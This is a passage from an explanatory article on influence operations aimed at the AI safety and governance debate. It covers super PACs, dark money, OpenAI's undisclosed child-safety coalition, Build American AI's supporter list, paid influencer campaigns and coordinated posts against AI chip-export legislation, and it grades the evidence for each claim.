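# Influence operations and propaganda aimed at AI safety and AI governance communities

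## Influence operations, lobbying and the people they aim at

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion or policy that hides who is behind it or what they want. In 2025 and 2026 a series of such campaigns, some proven and some only suspected, concerned how dangerous artificial intelligence is, whether governments should regulate it, and whether the people who warn about it should be taken seriously. Those people work in AI safety, which tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and in AI governance, which concerns the laws and institutions that should control AI. Some campaigns try to fool people in these fields, but more try to discredit them or to win over the public and lawmakers they hope to persuade.

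### Concealment as the test

Wanless and Pamment (2019), in *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?*, found no common terminology for influence operations and argued for a broad definition. A narrow definition is more useful here, because a broad one covers nearly all of politics. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) counts only "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience", regardless of whether the message is true or who is behind it. OpenAI applies much the same test when it reports on misuse of its models. The five campaigns in its *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) came from Russia (two of them), China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel, so the operator need not be a state.

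Whether a campaign is an influence operation does not depend on whether its claims are true. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely make the same complaint under their own names, and OpenAI itself called the debate legitimate. The campaign was an influence operation because the people behind the accounts hid who they were and why they had joined in. OpenAI has a stake in this finding, since it depends on data centres and believes that a related network was spreading false claims about ChatGPT. A false claim that someone makes openly under their own name is not an influence operation.

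Operators hide their involvement because it makes their messages more persuasive. *Deception and the Strategy of Influence* (B., Fleshman et al., 2020) states that people give more weight to information from a source they trust than to the same information from an adversary. A voter who knows that an AI investor paid for a warning about AI regulation will discount the warning, but won't do so if the investor's name is left off.

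Most of the field's jargon refers to particular ways of doing this. Astroturfing makes a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. Somebody coordinates the accounts centrally while they pose as independent citizens. According to *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, these accounts may or may not be automated or spread false news. A front group is an organisation that presents itself as independent while a hidden sponsor funds or runs it. A sock puppet is an online account with a false identity behind it. Employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency used such accounts to pose as Black Americans and as conservative activists, and sent direct messages to members of both communities.

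A false flag is an act staged to look like the work of one's opponents. The newsletter Obsolete, which is sharply critical of OpenAI, describes an alleged example. An X account named John Doomer posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction. The reporters Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston connected the account to a group that campaigns against AI regulation. If they are right, opponents of the so-called doomers created the persona.

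Narrative seeding places a claim in several outlets or accounts so that others repeat it as common knowledge. The Wire by Acutus, a news site, had the means to do this. Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, found that the site offered its articles free to any publisher, as a wire service would, and used its code to invite the crawlers that gather text for AI models. A claim published there could in principle reach a local paper or a chatbot's answer with no trace of its origin, although in practice the site attracted very little notice.

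Lobbying, advertising and ordinary argument can be lavish, one-sided and unfair without being influence operations. A registered lobbyist tells officials who the client is, and an advertisement names who paid for it. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* attacks the whole AI safety field, comparing it to a "censorship industry", and also attacks the politics of individual researchers. It is hostile but open criticism, because the Foundation for Freedom Online (2026) published it on its own website under its own name, so anyone can look up the group and decide how far to trust it.

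Some people use the term "influence operation" even when nothing is concealed. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) applies it to election spending by AI companies and their investors, which it also calls "an open effort". The Center campaigns for stricter election finance law, and its worry that a few rich donors drown out everyone else is reasonable. But that worry is about power, which is a separate issue from concealment.

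### Super PACs, dark money and the groups that use them

The awkward cases are those where the law allows partial concealment. In the United States, a super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes them. A dark-money group is a nonprofit, often a "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, that spends on politics without having to name its donors. When a 501(c)(4) gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing names the nonprofit, but the nonprofit's own donors usually remain undisclosed.

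Both camps in the American fight over AI regulation use both vehicles. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is the biggest AI super PAC network, and it opposes rules that it thinks would constrain innovation. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) traced $125 million of the network's money to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. OpenAI says the company itself has no affiliation with the group, but critics dispute this. Leading the Future passes most of what it spends to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic voters and American Mission for Republican voters.

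Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) directed by Nathan Leamer. Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*. Outsiders cannot tell whether AI companies or executives have also given to it directly. Leamer used to be a vice president at Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports that Zac Moffatt, who co-founded the firm, runs Leading the Future with Josh Vlasto, and that a former managing director of the firm is Build American AI's legal president. In 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Meta had hired Targeted Victory, allegedly to turn the American public against TikTok.

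Public First Action, on the other side, is a 501(c)(4) that calls for AI safety rules and stronger oversight and funds three super PACs, one for each party and one for both. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes directly with OpenAI, had given $20 million of that, and Public First Action did not have to disclose who gave the rest. Anthropic has since doubled its contribution to $40 million, on terms that bar the use of its money to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC side.

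Advertisements from both networks are borderline cases under the definition. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Super PACs funded by Public First Action also ran pro-Trump or anti-Trump messages depending on the audience. None of the examples Koltai picked out mentioned AI. These probably still count as advertising, because federal filings show the sponsor, or at least the organisation immediately behind the advertisement. But a Utah voter could not have learned from the advertisement itself what its backers wanted.

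### The community and what makes it a target

The AI safety and governance community is an informal group that includes researchers at AI companies, universities and nonprofits; advocacy groups; policy staff in think tanks and legislatures; and regular users of a few online forums, such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Many of its early members came from effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good with given resources, and EA donors still fund much of the work. The largest of those donors is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

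Encode comes up most often among the advocacy groups. It backed SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and criticised OpenAI's conversion towards a for-profit structure. OpenAI responded with a subpoena during its litigation with Elon Musk. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, calls the subpoena intimidation. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wants to know "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

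Much of the evidence here comes from The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit that monitors AI companies. It says it takes no direct corporate contributions from the companies it watches and no money from their leaders. Tyler Johnston writes most of the investigations in its publication, Model Republic. He wants AI regulation, OpenAI has subpoenaed his organisation, and he believes that an anonymous account with ties to Leading the Future's circle singled him out for attack. None of this makes his findings wrong. Much of what he publishes rests on website code, advertising data and public filings that others can check, and those parts deserve more trust than his inferences about motive.

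The AI safety and governance community is an easy target because it is small and its funding is concentrated. A handful of people speak for it in public, so discrediting three or four of them could damage the whole community. On a specialist forum, a few fake accounts could make a fringe view look common. Critics can say that the field's grants lead back to the same billionaire, which is persuasive because it is partly true. Concentrated funding also means that anyone who wants to change the field's direction has only a few people to persuade.

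Unlike those two features, the community's political weight is new. Its ability to influence legislation gives opponents a reason to campaign against it. State legislatures have passed laws that the community asked for, and crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, resigned with a public warning about AI that drew more than 170 million views, and many lawmakers began calling for regulation.

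### Three kinds of target

Some campaigns try to deceive community members directly. In April 2026 Calvin received an interview request from "Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter for Acutus. Johnston could find no such journalist, an AI-detection tool rated the email as entirely machine-written, and the code of Acutus's site contained settings for an "AI interviewer". The Internet Research Agency took the same approach earlier when it sent direct messages to American activists.

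Other campaigns try to discredit the community with outsiders. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) calls this "target degradation", in which operators discredit, intimidate or silence people who might contest their message, often after gathering personal information to make the attack more effective. An Acutus article about John Sherman, a broadcaster who warns about AI, fits this description well. Acutus says it contacted the clients of Sherman's unrelated video business and asked whether they planned to keep working with him.

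The wave of attacks that followed Coxon's resignation is harder to classify. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) sorted more than 10,000 posts into nine lines of attack and found that many of the loudest accounts were close to the AI industry or the White House. He also conceded that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism, and that some heavy posters had no known industry ties. Many of the people involved posted under their own names, and unless there was hidden coordination or payment, the attacks were a political pile-on rather than an influence operation.

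Other campaigns bypass the community and target the wider debate around it. Examples include the apparently Chinese accounts that complained about data centres and the paid promotion of Build American AI's message about the threat from Chinese AI. Lorenz, who received an offer to promote that message, reported in *WIRED* in May 2026 that marketing agencies were pitching influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video.

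Most of the documented cases are attempts to discredit the community or to shape the wider debate. Attempts to deceive insiders are rarer, and the Chen email may have been partly an attempt to discredit as well, since its questions were loaded and the articles on AI that Acutus published were largely hostile to regulation. The imbalance may be real, but it may also reflect what investigators can see. A public campaign leaves advertising data and thousands of posts, while someone who patiently maintains a convincing false persona on a forum gives no one a reason to investigate.

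### Grading the evidence

Accusations in this area are often made without proof, so it helps to sort claims into three grades. A claim is *documented* if records or an admission establish it, *indicated* if several independent signs support it but don't settle it, and *alleged* if it rests on someone's assertion or on association alone. Each claim gets its own grade, because it may be certain that a campaign happened but unclear who sponsored it.

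Two claims about Acutus deserve very different grades. Its use of AI to produce articles is documented, because the site's own public code contained a button for generating story drafts and fields for the "AI interviewer". The evidence linking it to Leading the Future was weaker at first. Patrick Hynes, a public relations executive, had promoted its articles; his firm listed Targeted Victory as a client; and Targeted Victory's co-founder runs Leading the Future. These connections form a single chain rather than several independent signs. Shared talking points on AI added a little evidence, perhaps enough for a grade of "indicated". Futurism, reporting on the investigation, called the connections "not a smoking gun".

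Leading the Future then stated that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and that it had dropped the vendor. This admission establishes a working connection between the site and one of the super PAC's contractors, but it does not show that Leading the Future knew, which the group denies. The claim that OpenAI was also involved remains an allegation.

Claims of coordination need the same care. In January 2026 more than a dozen conservative influencers posted strikingly similar objections to a bill restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, rightly took the resemblance as a hint of an organised effort, but the resemblance doesn't show who organised any such effort or whether anyone paid. A refusal to comment doesn't raise a claim's grade either. Google's and Meta's advertising data had already documented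 the spending on paid sign-up advertisements when Build American AI and Leading the Future left Transformer's questions about the advertisements unanswered.

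## Front groups and purchased supporter lists

A front group can make a company's request for a law look as if it came from parents or small nonprofits. The sponsor creates or pays for an organisation with a civic-sounding name. Staff or consultants then invite real groups to join, often by asking them to endorse something so mild that few would refuse. The organisers later show lawmakers and reporters the membership page as proof of independent support. The members may be sincere and may not know who is behind the invitation. A supporter list works the same way, but with individuals, whom organisers can recruit through advertisements.

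### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

The best-documented case in AI policy began with a dispute in California over children's use of chatbots. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict minors' use of AI companions. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, apps and games for families, had co-sponsored the bill, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

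Common Sense Media then tried to bypass the governor with a ballot initiative, which Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* dates to 22 October. The initiative would have barred minors from some chatbots and set damages for harm that chatbots caused. OpenAI filed a rival initiative on 5 December, which largely repeated a law that Newsom had already signed. CalMatters (2026) reported that, under the terms of both measures, whichever got more "yes" votes would win. OpenAI's milder version could therefore have cancelled the stricter one even if voters approved both, and critics called it manipulative for that reason.

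The two sides merged their proposals in January 2026 as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) announced the deal on 9 January, said it had written the text itself and welcomed OpenAI's "full support", so OpenAI's backing was public from the start. The joint measure required age checks, independent safety audits and a ban on advertising aimed at children. It left out the original's bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense Media was an appealing partner because voters, lawmakers and parents trust it.

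Many other child-safety advocates disliked the deal. In a letter to lawmakers described in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, two groups that had sponsored earlier AI laws in the state argued that the Act covered only "severe harms", defined so narrowly that companies could escape liability for damage to children's mental health. John Bennett, who runs one of the groups, also objected that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI alone, and that any later change would need the approval of two-thirds of the legislature. In March the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the initiative. EPIC (2026) wrote that the measure "was designed to protect OpenAI, not children". Opposition from so many established advocates made a coalition of groups in favour useful to OpenAI.

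OpenAI had already set up a political committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. Three of its lawyers formed the committee on 8 January 2026, the day before the public announcement of the merged measure. The *San Francisco Standard* broke the story on 1 April, and *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From* (Zukas, 2026) gives the fullest summary of its findings. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in January that OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the Act. It is unclear how much of that money reached the coalition, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*, but the *Standard* found that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder.

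In February the coalition emailed child-safety groups to recruit them, describing the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the fine print of an attached flyer, where the law required it. The campaign then turned from the ballot to the legislature, and in March its public affairs firms asked groups to endorse vague and fairly uncontroversial "core policy principles for AI child safety". This time OpenAI's name didn't appear in the emails or the flyer's fine print, and it was also missing from the coalition's homepage and membership page.

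The coalition launched publicly on 17 March with fourteen member organisations. Two of them resigned after they learned of OpenAI's role, and a third first heard about it when the *Standard* called. Neither Zukas nor Wilkins names the two that resigned. The headline of Wilkins's article, *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*, is slightly inaccurate, since the money went to the coalition and not to the groups it recruited. Wilkins reports that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's role before joining and declined because he didn't want the company writing its own rules. One nonprofit leader, speaking anonymously, did not accuse the organisers of lying but called their emails "pretty misleading".

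Some of the emails also named the offices of certain state assembly members as collaborators. Those members told the *Standard* that they had not discussed any bill with the coalition, and one office did not know who belonged to it. If the *Standard*'s reporting is accurate, the coalition was using lawmakers' names to attract nonprofits whose support was meant to impress lawmakers.

At least one news outlet also took the coalition to be separate from OpenAI. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises an NBC Bay Area report in which OpenAI was "joining forces with" the group. A viewer would have thought that parents and teachers had organised first and OpenAI had joined later.

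OpenAI's answer did not address any of this. According to The News International's *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure*, the company and the coalition's members replied, "We are fighting for the strongest child AI safety law in the nation". Gizmodo asked OpenAI for comment and had not received a reply by publication.

OpenAI has a better defence than the one it gave, which is that it disclosed its sponsorship in a state filing. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which its lawyer Ann O'Leary signed on 22 January and filed with the state, gives the committee a registered name that includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Anyone who looked the committee up in California's records could have found its sponsor. The filing establishes that OpenAI was behind the coalition and that it did not hide this from regulators. But the people who most needed to know were staff at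 small nonprofits who had been sent an email, and they had no particular reason to look for a campaign finance form.

The evidence about the emails is less direct because it comes from the *Standard*'s reporting, which many other articles repeated without independently confirming it. But several recruits gave the *Standard* similar accounts, and OpenAI did not dispute any of them in its published reply. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, looked at the website and told the *Standard* that it met the "classic definition of astroturfing".

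The suggestion that OpenAI did this to enrich its chief executive, Sam Altman, is much weaker. Zukas and Gizmodo both note that Altman also has a leading role in a company that sells identity checks, which could benefit if the law required platforms to verify ages. Neither offers evidence that this affected the campaign, and OpenAI's wish to avoid a stricter law explains the campaign well enough. Zukas also writes for the blog of a company that sells a VPN (a tool for private browsing), which could profit from alarm about online identity checks.

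### Build American AI's half a million supporters

By early 2026, Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, was promoting a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates. Its sign-up advertisements asked people to help American AI "beat China" by handing over their contact details. Transformer checked Google's and Meta's advertising data and found that by the start of March these advertisements had cost $500,000 to $600,000 and drawn 10 million to 12 million views.

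If the advertisements produced all 500,000 names, each name cost roughly $1.00 ($500,000 ÷ 500,000) to $1.20 ($600,000 ÷ 500,000), and between 4.2% and 5% of views led to a sign-up.

Both results depend on assumptions that probably aren't quite true. Transformer concluded only that advertising appeared to be the main source of the list, so some names may have come from elsewhere. If a fifth of them did, the price of each remaining name rises to between $1.25 and $1.50, and the sign-up rate falls to between 3.3% and 4%. The calculation also depends on nobody having signed up twice, and it leaves out the cost of making the advertisements and running the campaign. The sign-up rate is measured per view, and someone who saw an advertisement five times before signing up counts as five views, so the share of people who signed up could be a good deal higher than 5%. Leading the Future's leaders later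 told the political news outlet Punchbowl that the list had grown to nearly a million, but that number can't be compared with spending figures that end in March.

Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, also oversaw a $10 million advertising campaign for federal preemption, a national law that would override the states' AI laws. The sign-up advertisements for the list cost about a twentieth of that. If the names were spread evenly over the country's 435 House districts, Build American AI would have about 1,150 in each, enough to send any member of Congress a substantial number of letters.

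A name on the list is good evidence that somebody, most likely a real person, saw an advertisement and typed in their details, but it is weak evidence of what that person thinks of AI policy. One advertisement declared that "Congress must act now", and another asked viewers to support President Trump's call for a national standard. A person who wanted stricter rules on AI could have signed up in response to either. Yet Build American AI and its affiliates had never set out what the national standard should contain, and they had backed efforts to overturn state laws. The group's website offered supporters a template letter to legislators with the line "let's clear away unnecessary regulations". Other advertisements openly opposed "state-by-state AI rules". Nobody can work out how many of the 500,000 agree with the group's actual position without knowing how many signed up through each advertisement.

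A name on the list also does not show that the person will do anything. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, called the list "vaporware". He has a strong incentive to belittle it, but the burden of proof lies with Build American AI, which could publish how many supporters have written to a legislator, attended a meeting or opened its emails. The list does give the group a way to contact people who might act.

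### The model from the crypto industry

The cryptocurrency industry had already found that a list like this can be useful even if very few of the people on it ever act. Fairshake, a super PAC that got much of its money from the crypto exchange Coinbase, helped make crypto the biggest-spending industry in the 2024 elections. Coinbase also created a 501(c)(4) called Stand With Crypto, which had no formal connection to Fairshake, though their efforts often aligned. Stand With Crypto complemented Fairshake's spending by supplying ordinary people who seemed to want the same policies.

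Stand With Crypto gave candidates letter grades for their positions on crypto. It set up local chapters whose members wrote to and called their representatives, and it took supporters to the Capitol at least four times. Most of the people it signed up never became serious organisers. Transformer argues that they were valuable anyway, because they turned a story about a few executives with niche demands into one about the "crypto voter". Politicians who dismissed the industry risked seeming to dismiss their own constituents. Reporters who found little sign that there were many crypto voters felt obliged to add that Stand With Crypto's figures suggested otherwise.

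AI companies need this more than crypto companies did, since voters in both parties resent the influence of billionaire technology executives. Some of the same people are also involved. Lehane, who praised the credibility of Common Sense Media, often gets credit for designing the crypto strategy. Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, is also a spokesman for Fairshake. A vice president of Moffatt's consulting firm, Targeted Victory, ran Stand With Crypto. Build American AI has sent candidates a questionnaire much like the one used for the crypto grades. People who won one campaign this way would naturally try it again, though none of this proves that anyone is following a written plan.

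### Digital First and American Resolve

Before he ran Build American AI, Leamer was best known as executive director of the Digital First Project, which described itself as a nonprofit working to close the digital divide and promote "market-friendly policies". In that role he wrote opinion pieces, endorsed cabinet nominees and submitted a comment on the federal government's AI Action Plan. Congressional committees and the White House quoted him.

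Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* revealed that Digital First did not legally exist as a nonprofit. When Transformer asked about its status, Leamer replied that it was "a project within American Resolve", a 501(c)(4) that Stephen DeMaura had set up in 2022. DeMaura and Leamer were both vice presidents of Targeted Victory at the time.

American Resolve's tax filings show where its money went:

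| Year | Donations and other revenue | Total spending | Paid to Targeted Victory | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $505,000 | $266,405 | $200,405 | 75% |
| 2023 | $547,000 | $399,473 | $344,038 | 86% |

American Resolve paid Targeted Victory about $544,000 over the two years, which was 82% of its spending and a little over half of its revenue. The nonprofit reported no payroll in 2022. Its filing for 2024 shows $157,500 in spending, with no breakdown. A partner at Targeted Victory now runs American Resolve. Its secretary, Jill Barclay, also came from the firm and is now president of Build American AI.

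The arrangement is unusual because people from Targeted Victory were on both sides of the transaction. When a consultancy's own executives create the client, nobody is there to ask whether the client needs the service or could get it for less. Some of this could still have an innocent explanation. A small advocacy group with no employees has to buy its work from somebody, and a consulting firm can place advertisements more cheaply than an amateur could. The filings describe the payments as media and field services, which are the kind of services Targeted Victory sells.

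The arrangement could also hide a donor's identity. A donor could give to American Resolve, which could then hire Targeted Victory to run a campaign under Digital First's name. The public would see a think tank's opinion, with no mention of the donor. It is unknown whether anyone used the arrangement this way. Transformer notes that Digital First ran advertisements against TikTok in early 2023, the year after the report of Targeted Victory's anti-TikTok work for Meta. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that Meta paid for the advertisements, since Targeted Victory could have had other clients who disliked TikTok.

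In 2022 American Resolve made a smaller payment, of $20,000, to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group. This raises a similar question about overlapping roles, because Leamer sat on its board and DeMaura was one of its officers. Leamer referred questions about the grant to the two organisations, and the Alliance said it does not comment on grants.

Leamer responded mainly by attacking Transformer. He said that the publication and its staff had taken money from or worked for Open Philanthropy, the Center for Effective Altruism and the Tarbell Center, and that all three were on "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". Transformer's publisher does have ties to the AI safety world, and readers should know that. But the figures come from tax filings that anyone can check, and Leamer himself confirmed that Digital First was not a separate organisation. Transformer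 also links to a list of its own donors. Leamer did not name any donors to Digital First, American Resolve or Build American AI when Transformer asked him for them.

### Ordinary advocacy, and what was hidden

Defenders of these campaigns can fairly reply that everyone in politics buys advertisements and recruits allies. Public First Action launched a $15 million project in July 2026 to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The group also presents itself as an opponent of "Big Tech", although the only donor it had disclosed when Transformer examined Build American AI's list was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

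Critics of AI companies also build coalitions. Common Sense Media (2025) announced a letter from 77 organisations urging Congress to reject a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign to get politicians to refuse money from the super PAC Leading the Future, says it has more than 50 allied groups and asks website visitors to add their names. The website is not very fair to its opponents. It says "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, but the people it then lists are individual donors.

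The organisers of both coalitions put their own names on them, though. Groups that signed the 2025 letter knew that Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance were leading it, and so did any member of Congress who read the announcement. The organisers of OpenAI's coalition could have disclosed the company's role with one sentence in their emails. They would have lost some members, but perhaps only a few, since only two of the fourteen are known to have left once they found out. By leaving it out, the organisers denied the groups an informed choice, and lawmakers who saw the membership page could not tell which members had knowingly sided with OpenAI.

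Build American AI hid less. Its link to Leading the Future and its advertising data were both public. It misled mostly through the word "grassroots", which implies that people organised themselves. A politician who knew that the group had spent about a dollar per name would have given the list far less weight. Any other donors to the group remain secret, as the law permits.

Digital First is the most troubling of the three, even though the sums were small. People who read Leamer's comments could not have known that Digital First was a project of another nonprofit, American Resolve, or that a consulting firm's executives had created American Resolve and sent most of its spending to the firm. Those facts are now documented, but the donors who gave American Resolve more than $1 million in its first two years remain unidentified. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whose views Digital First was paid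 to promote, or whether Leamer would have argued the same thing without being paid.

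## Paid influencers and placed articles

An organisation that wants its message to come from someone trusted can also pay people who already have an audience. The client hires a marketing agency and tells it what to promote. The agency then offers creators, people who earn money from their social media posts, a fee and a brief with talking points and sometimes sample sentences. Someone may also buy an article on a news or opinion site for the creators to link to. Readers who see the same claim from several people they follow, along with an article that seems to support it, may conclude that the claim is widely held. The creators may not know who the client is, and readers may not know that a client or agency was involved.

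### Build American AI's lifestyle videos

Taylor Lorenz's May 2026 *WIRED* article describes the first half of this process. The agency that approached her, SM4, was working for Build American AI, and several other creators told her they had received similar offers. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, reprints long passages of her article in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). Its own commentary is less careful than her reporting.

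The campaign had two phases, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. In the first, influencers posted about family routines or productivity and spoke favourably of American AI. Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, explained in early April how AI kept her organised and added that "it's important we keep building it here in the US". Uche Madson, a mother in Virginia with 412,000 Instagram followers, made a similar point about investment and jobs.

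The second phase was about China. An SM4 staffer told Lorenz that the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important", and the $5,000 TikTok deals were for such messages. In one sample script, the creator says she has "just learned" that China is trying hard to beat the United States in AI. She warns that China could get her children's personal data and take American jobs, and finishes with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" A creator who read out this script would be describing a personal discovery she had not made, though Build American AI may sincerely believe that losing to China would be dangerous and is entitled to argue that.

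Build American AI's briefing document described the audience so far as "left-leaning female lifestyle and family". The group wanted to add left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about their lifestyles. Left-leaning viewers would probably distrust a message from a network that billionaire investors fund and a Republican consultant helps run, so leaving out the sponsor's name was especially useful. Some creators declined the work because they disliked the emphasis on China or did not want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages.

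Linke and Madson both labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither named the advertiser or answered *WIRED*'s questions. The Tech Oversight Project's description of the posts as "undisclosed" is therefore only partly right. A viewer who noticed the label on Linke's video could easily have assumed that a company selling an AI scheduling app had paid for it. The posts meet the definition of an influence operation more clearly than Leading the Future's election advertisements do, because federal filings show who paid for those.

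According to The Tech Oversight Project, a Republican operative answered *WIRED*'s request for comment about this left-leaning content. The agency said it reported directly to Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. When Transformer later asked about OpenAI's role in the network, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. He was answering a different question, but his reply fits the agency's account.

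Build American AI is documented as the client for the videos, but it is less clear whose money paid for them. Nathan Leamer told Transformer by text message in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say". Hunt replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that neither the company nor Greg and Anna Brockman had donated to Build American AI. The Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI, so Leamer may have said "OpenAI" when he meant its president's donation. His statement still deserves more weight than a critic's guess because he runs the organisation, but OpenAI's funding of it is only alleged.

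Videos like these are cheap for a group of this size. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that Build American AI had about $50 million in cash at the end of August. A hundred videos at $5,000 each would have cost 1% of that, before the agency's fee. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group had planned from the start to spend heavily on conventional issue advertising. Influencers could reach people who would ignore a political advertisement.

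### The posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act

Nobody has produced written instructions or a contract behind the burst of posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, so the argument that they were coordinated rests on the posts themselves. Brian Mast, a Republican congressman from Florida, had introduced the bill in December 2025. It would let Congress review and block exports of advanced AI chips to American adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. On 14 January, President Trump formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The next morning, conservative influencers began attacking the bill, which had received little public attention until then.

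Johnston quoted twelve accounts that posted within about 27 hours of each other. The largest had 1.8 million followers. Seven said the bill would "strip" Trump of power or used a close variation. Three named the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, and two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two accounts typed "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I, an error that people rarely make unless they are copying text.

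Some of this could be imitation. The second account to make the typing error posted three hours after the first, and more than an hour separated the two uses of the "Deep State" phrase. But imitation doesn't explain why so many people took an interest in an obscure export bill on the same day. Two of them, Brad Parscale and Peter St Onge, posted six minutes apart on the first morning. Shared talking points are the most likely explanation, which makes coordination "indicated" on the scale used here.

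Several of the talking points were false. One account claimed that "degenerate Democrats" had sponsored the bill, when all its sponsors at the time were Republicans. Laura Loomer warned that Jeffries could use it to approve chip sales to China, although it would only let Congress block them. The complaint that the bill would weaken the president is fairer, because it would add a check on his decisions. But a similar law has covered arms exports since 1976, and few people think it takes away presidents' control over foreign policy.

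Johnston suspects a public relations firm called Influenceable. In 2025 the journalist Nick Sortor revealed that the firm had paid influencers $1,000 or more per post to criticise a plan to stop people buying soda with food assistance. Johnston linked six of the twelve accounts to the firm's earlier campaigns, though some of those links are little more than praise for a film the firm promoted. Loomer, one of the six, has strongly denied that anyone pays her for posts.

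Nvidia had the most obvious motive to pay for the attacks. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the bill, and the company stood to lose billions of dollars in sales. But the White House also had a reason to protect the president's authority, and David Sacks, then its adviser on AI, shared one of the posts with the comment "Correct". Johnston acknowledges that political allies could have passed the talking points around for free. Nvidia and Influenceable did not answer the questions he sent them on a Friday night. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation also reported on the "near-identical attacks", so people who want AI regulation were not the only ones who were suspicious. But it credited Model Republic with the discovery, so its report is not independent confirmation.

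A similar burst followed in February against Florida's House Bill 1007, which would regulate large data centres. In *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, Johnston quoted seven posts from five accounts, one of which had also attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act. All seven warned of higher costs, and three tagged both the speaker of the Florida House and the White House. The posts stopped the night before a committee hearing, where the bill passed by 24 votes to 1. Johnston points out that both bursts lasted 27 hours, but he chose which posts to include, so the match is probably a coincidence. He also found better evidence, which is that one of the January posters, Gentry Gevers, had worked as a recruiter for Influenceable. He still wrote that this was "not a smoking gun", since the same influencers may work for several firms or post without pay.

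### Urban Legend's tracked links

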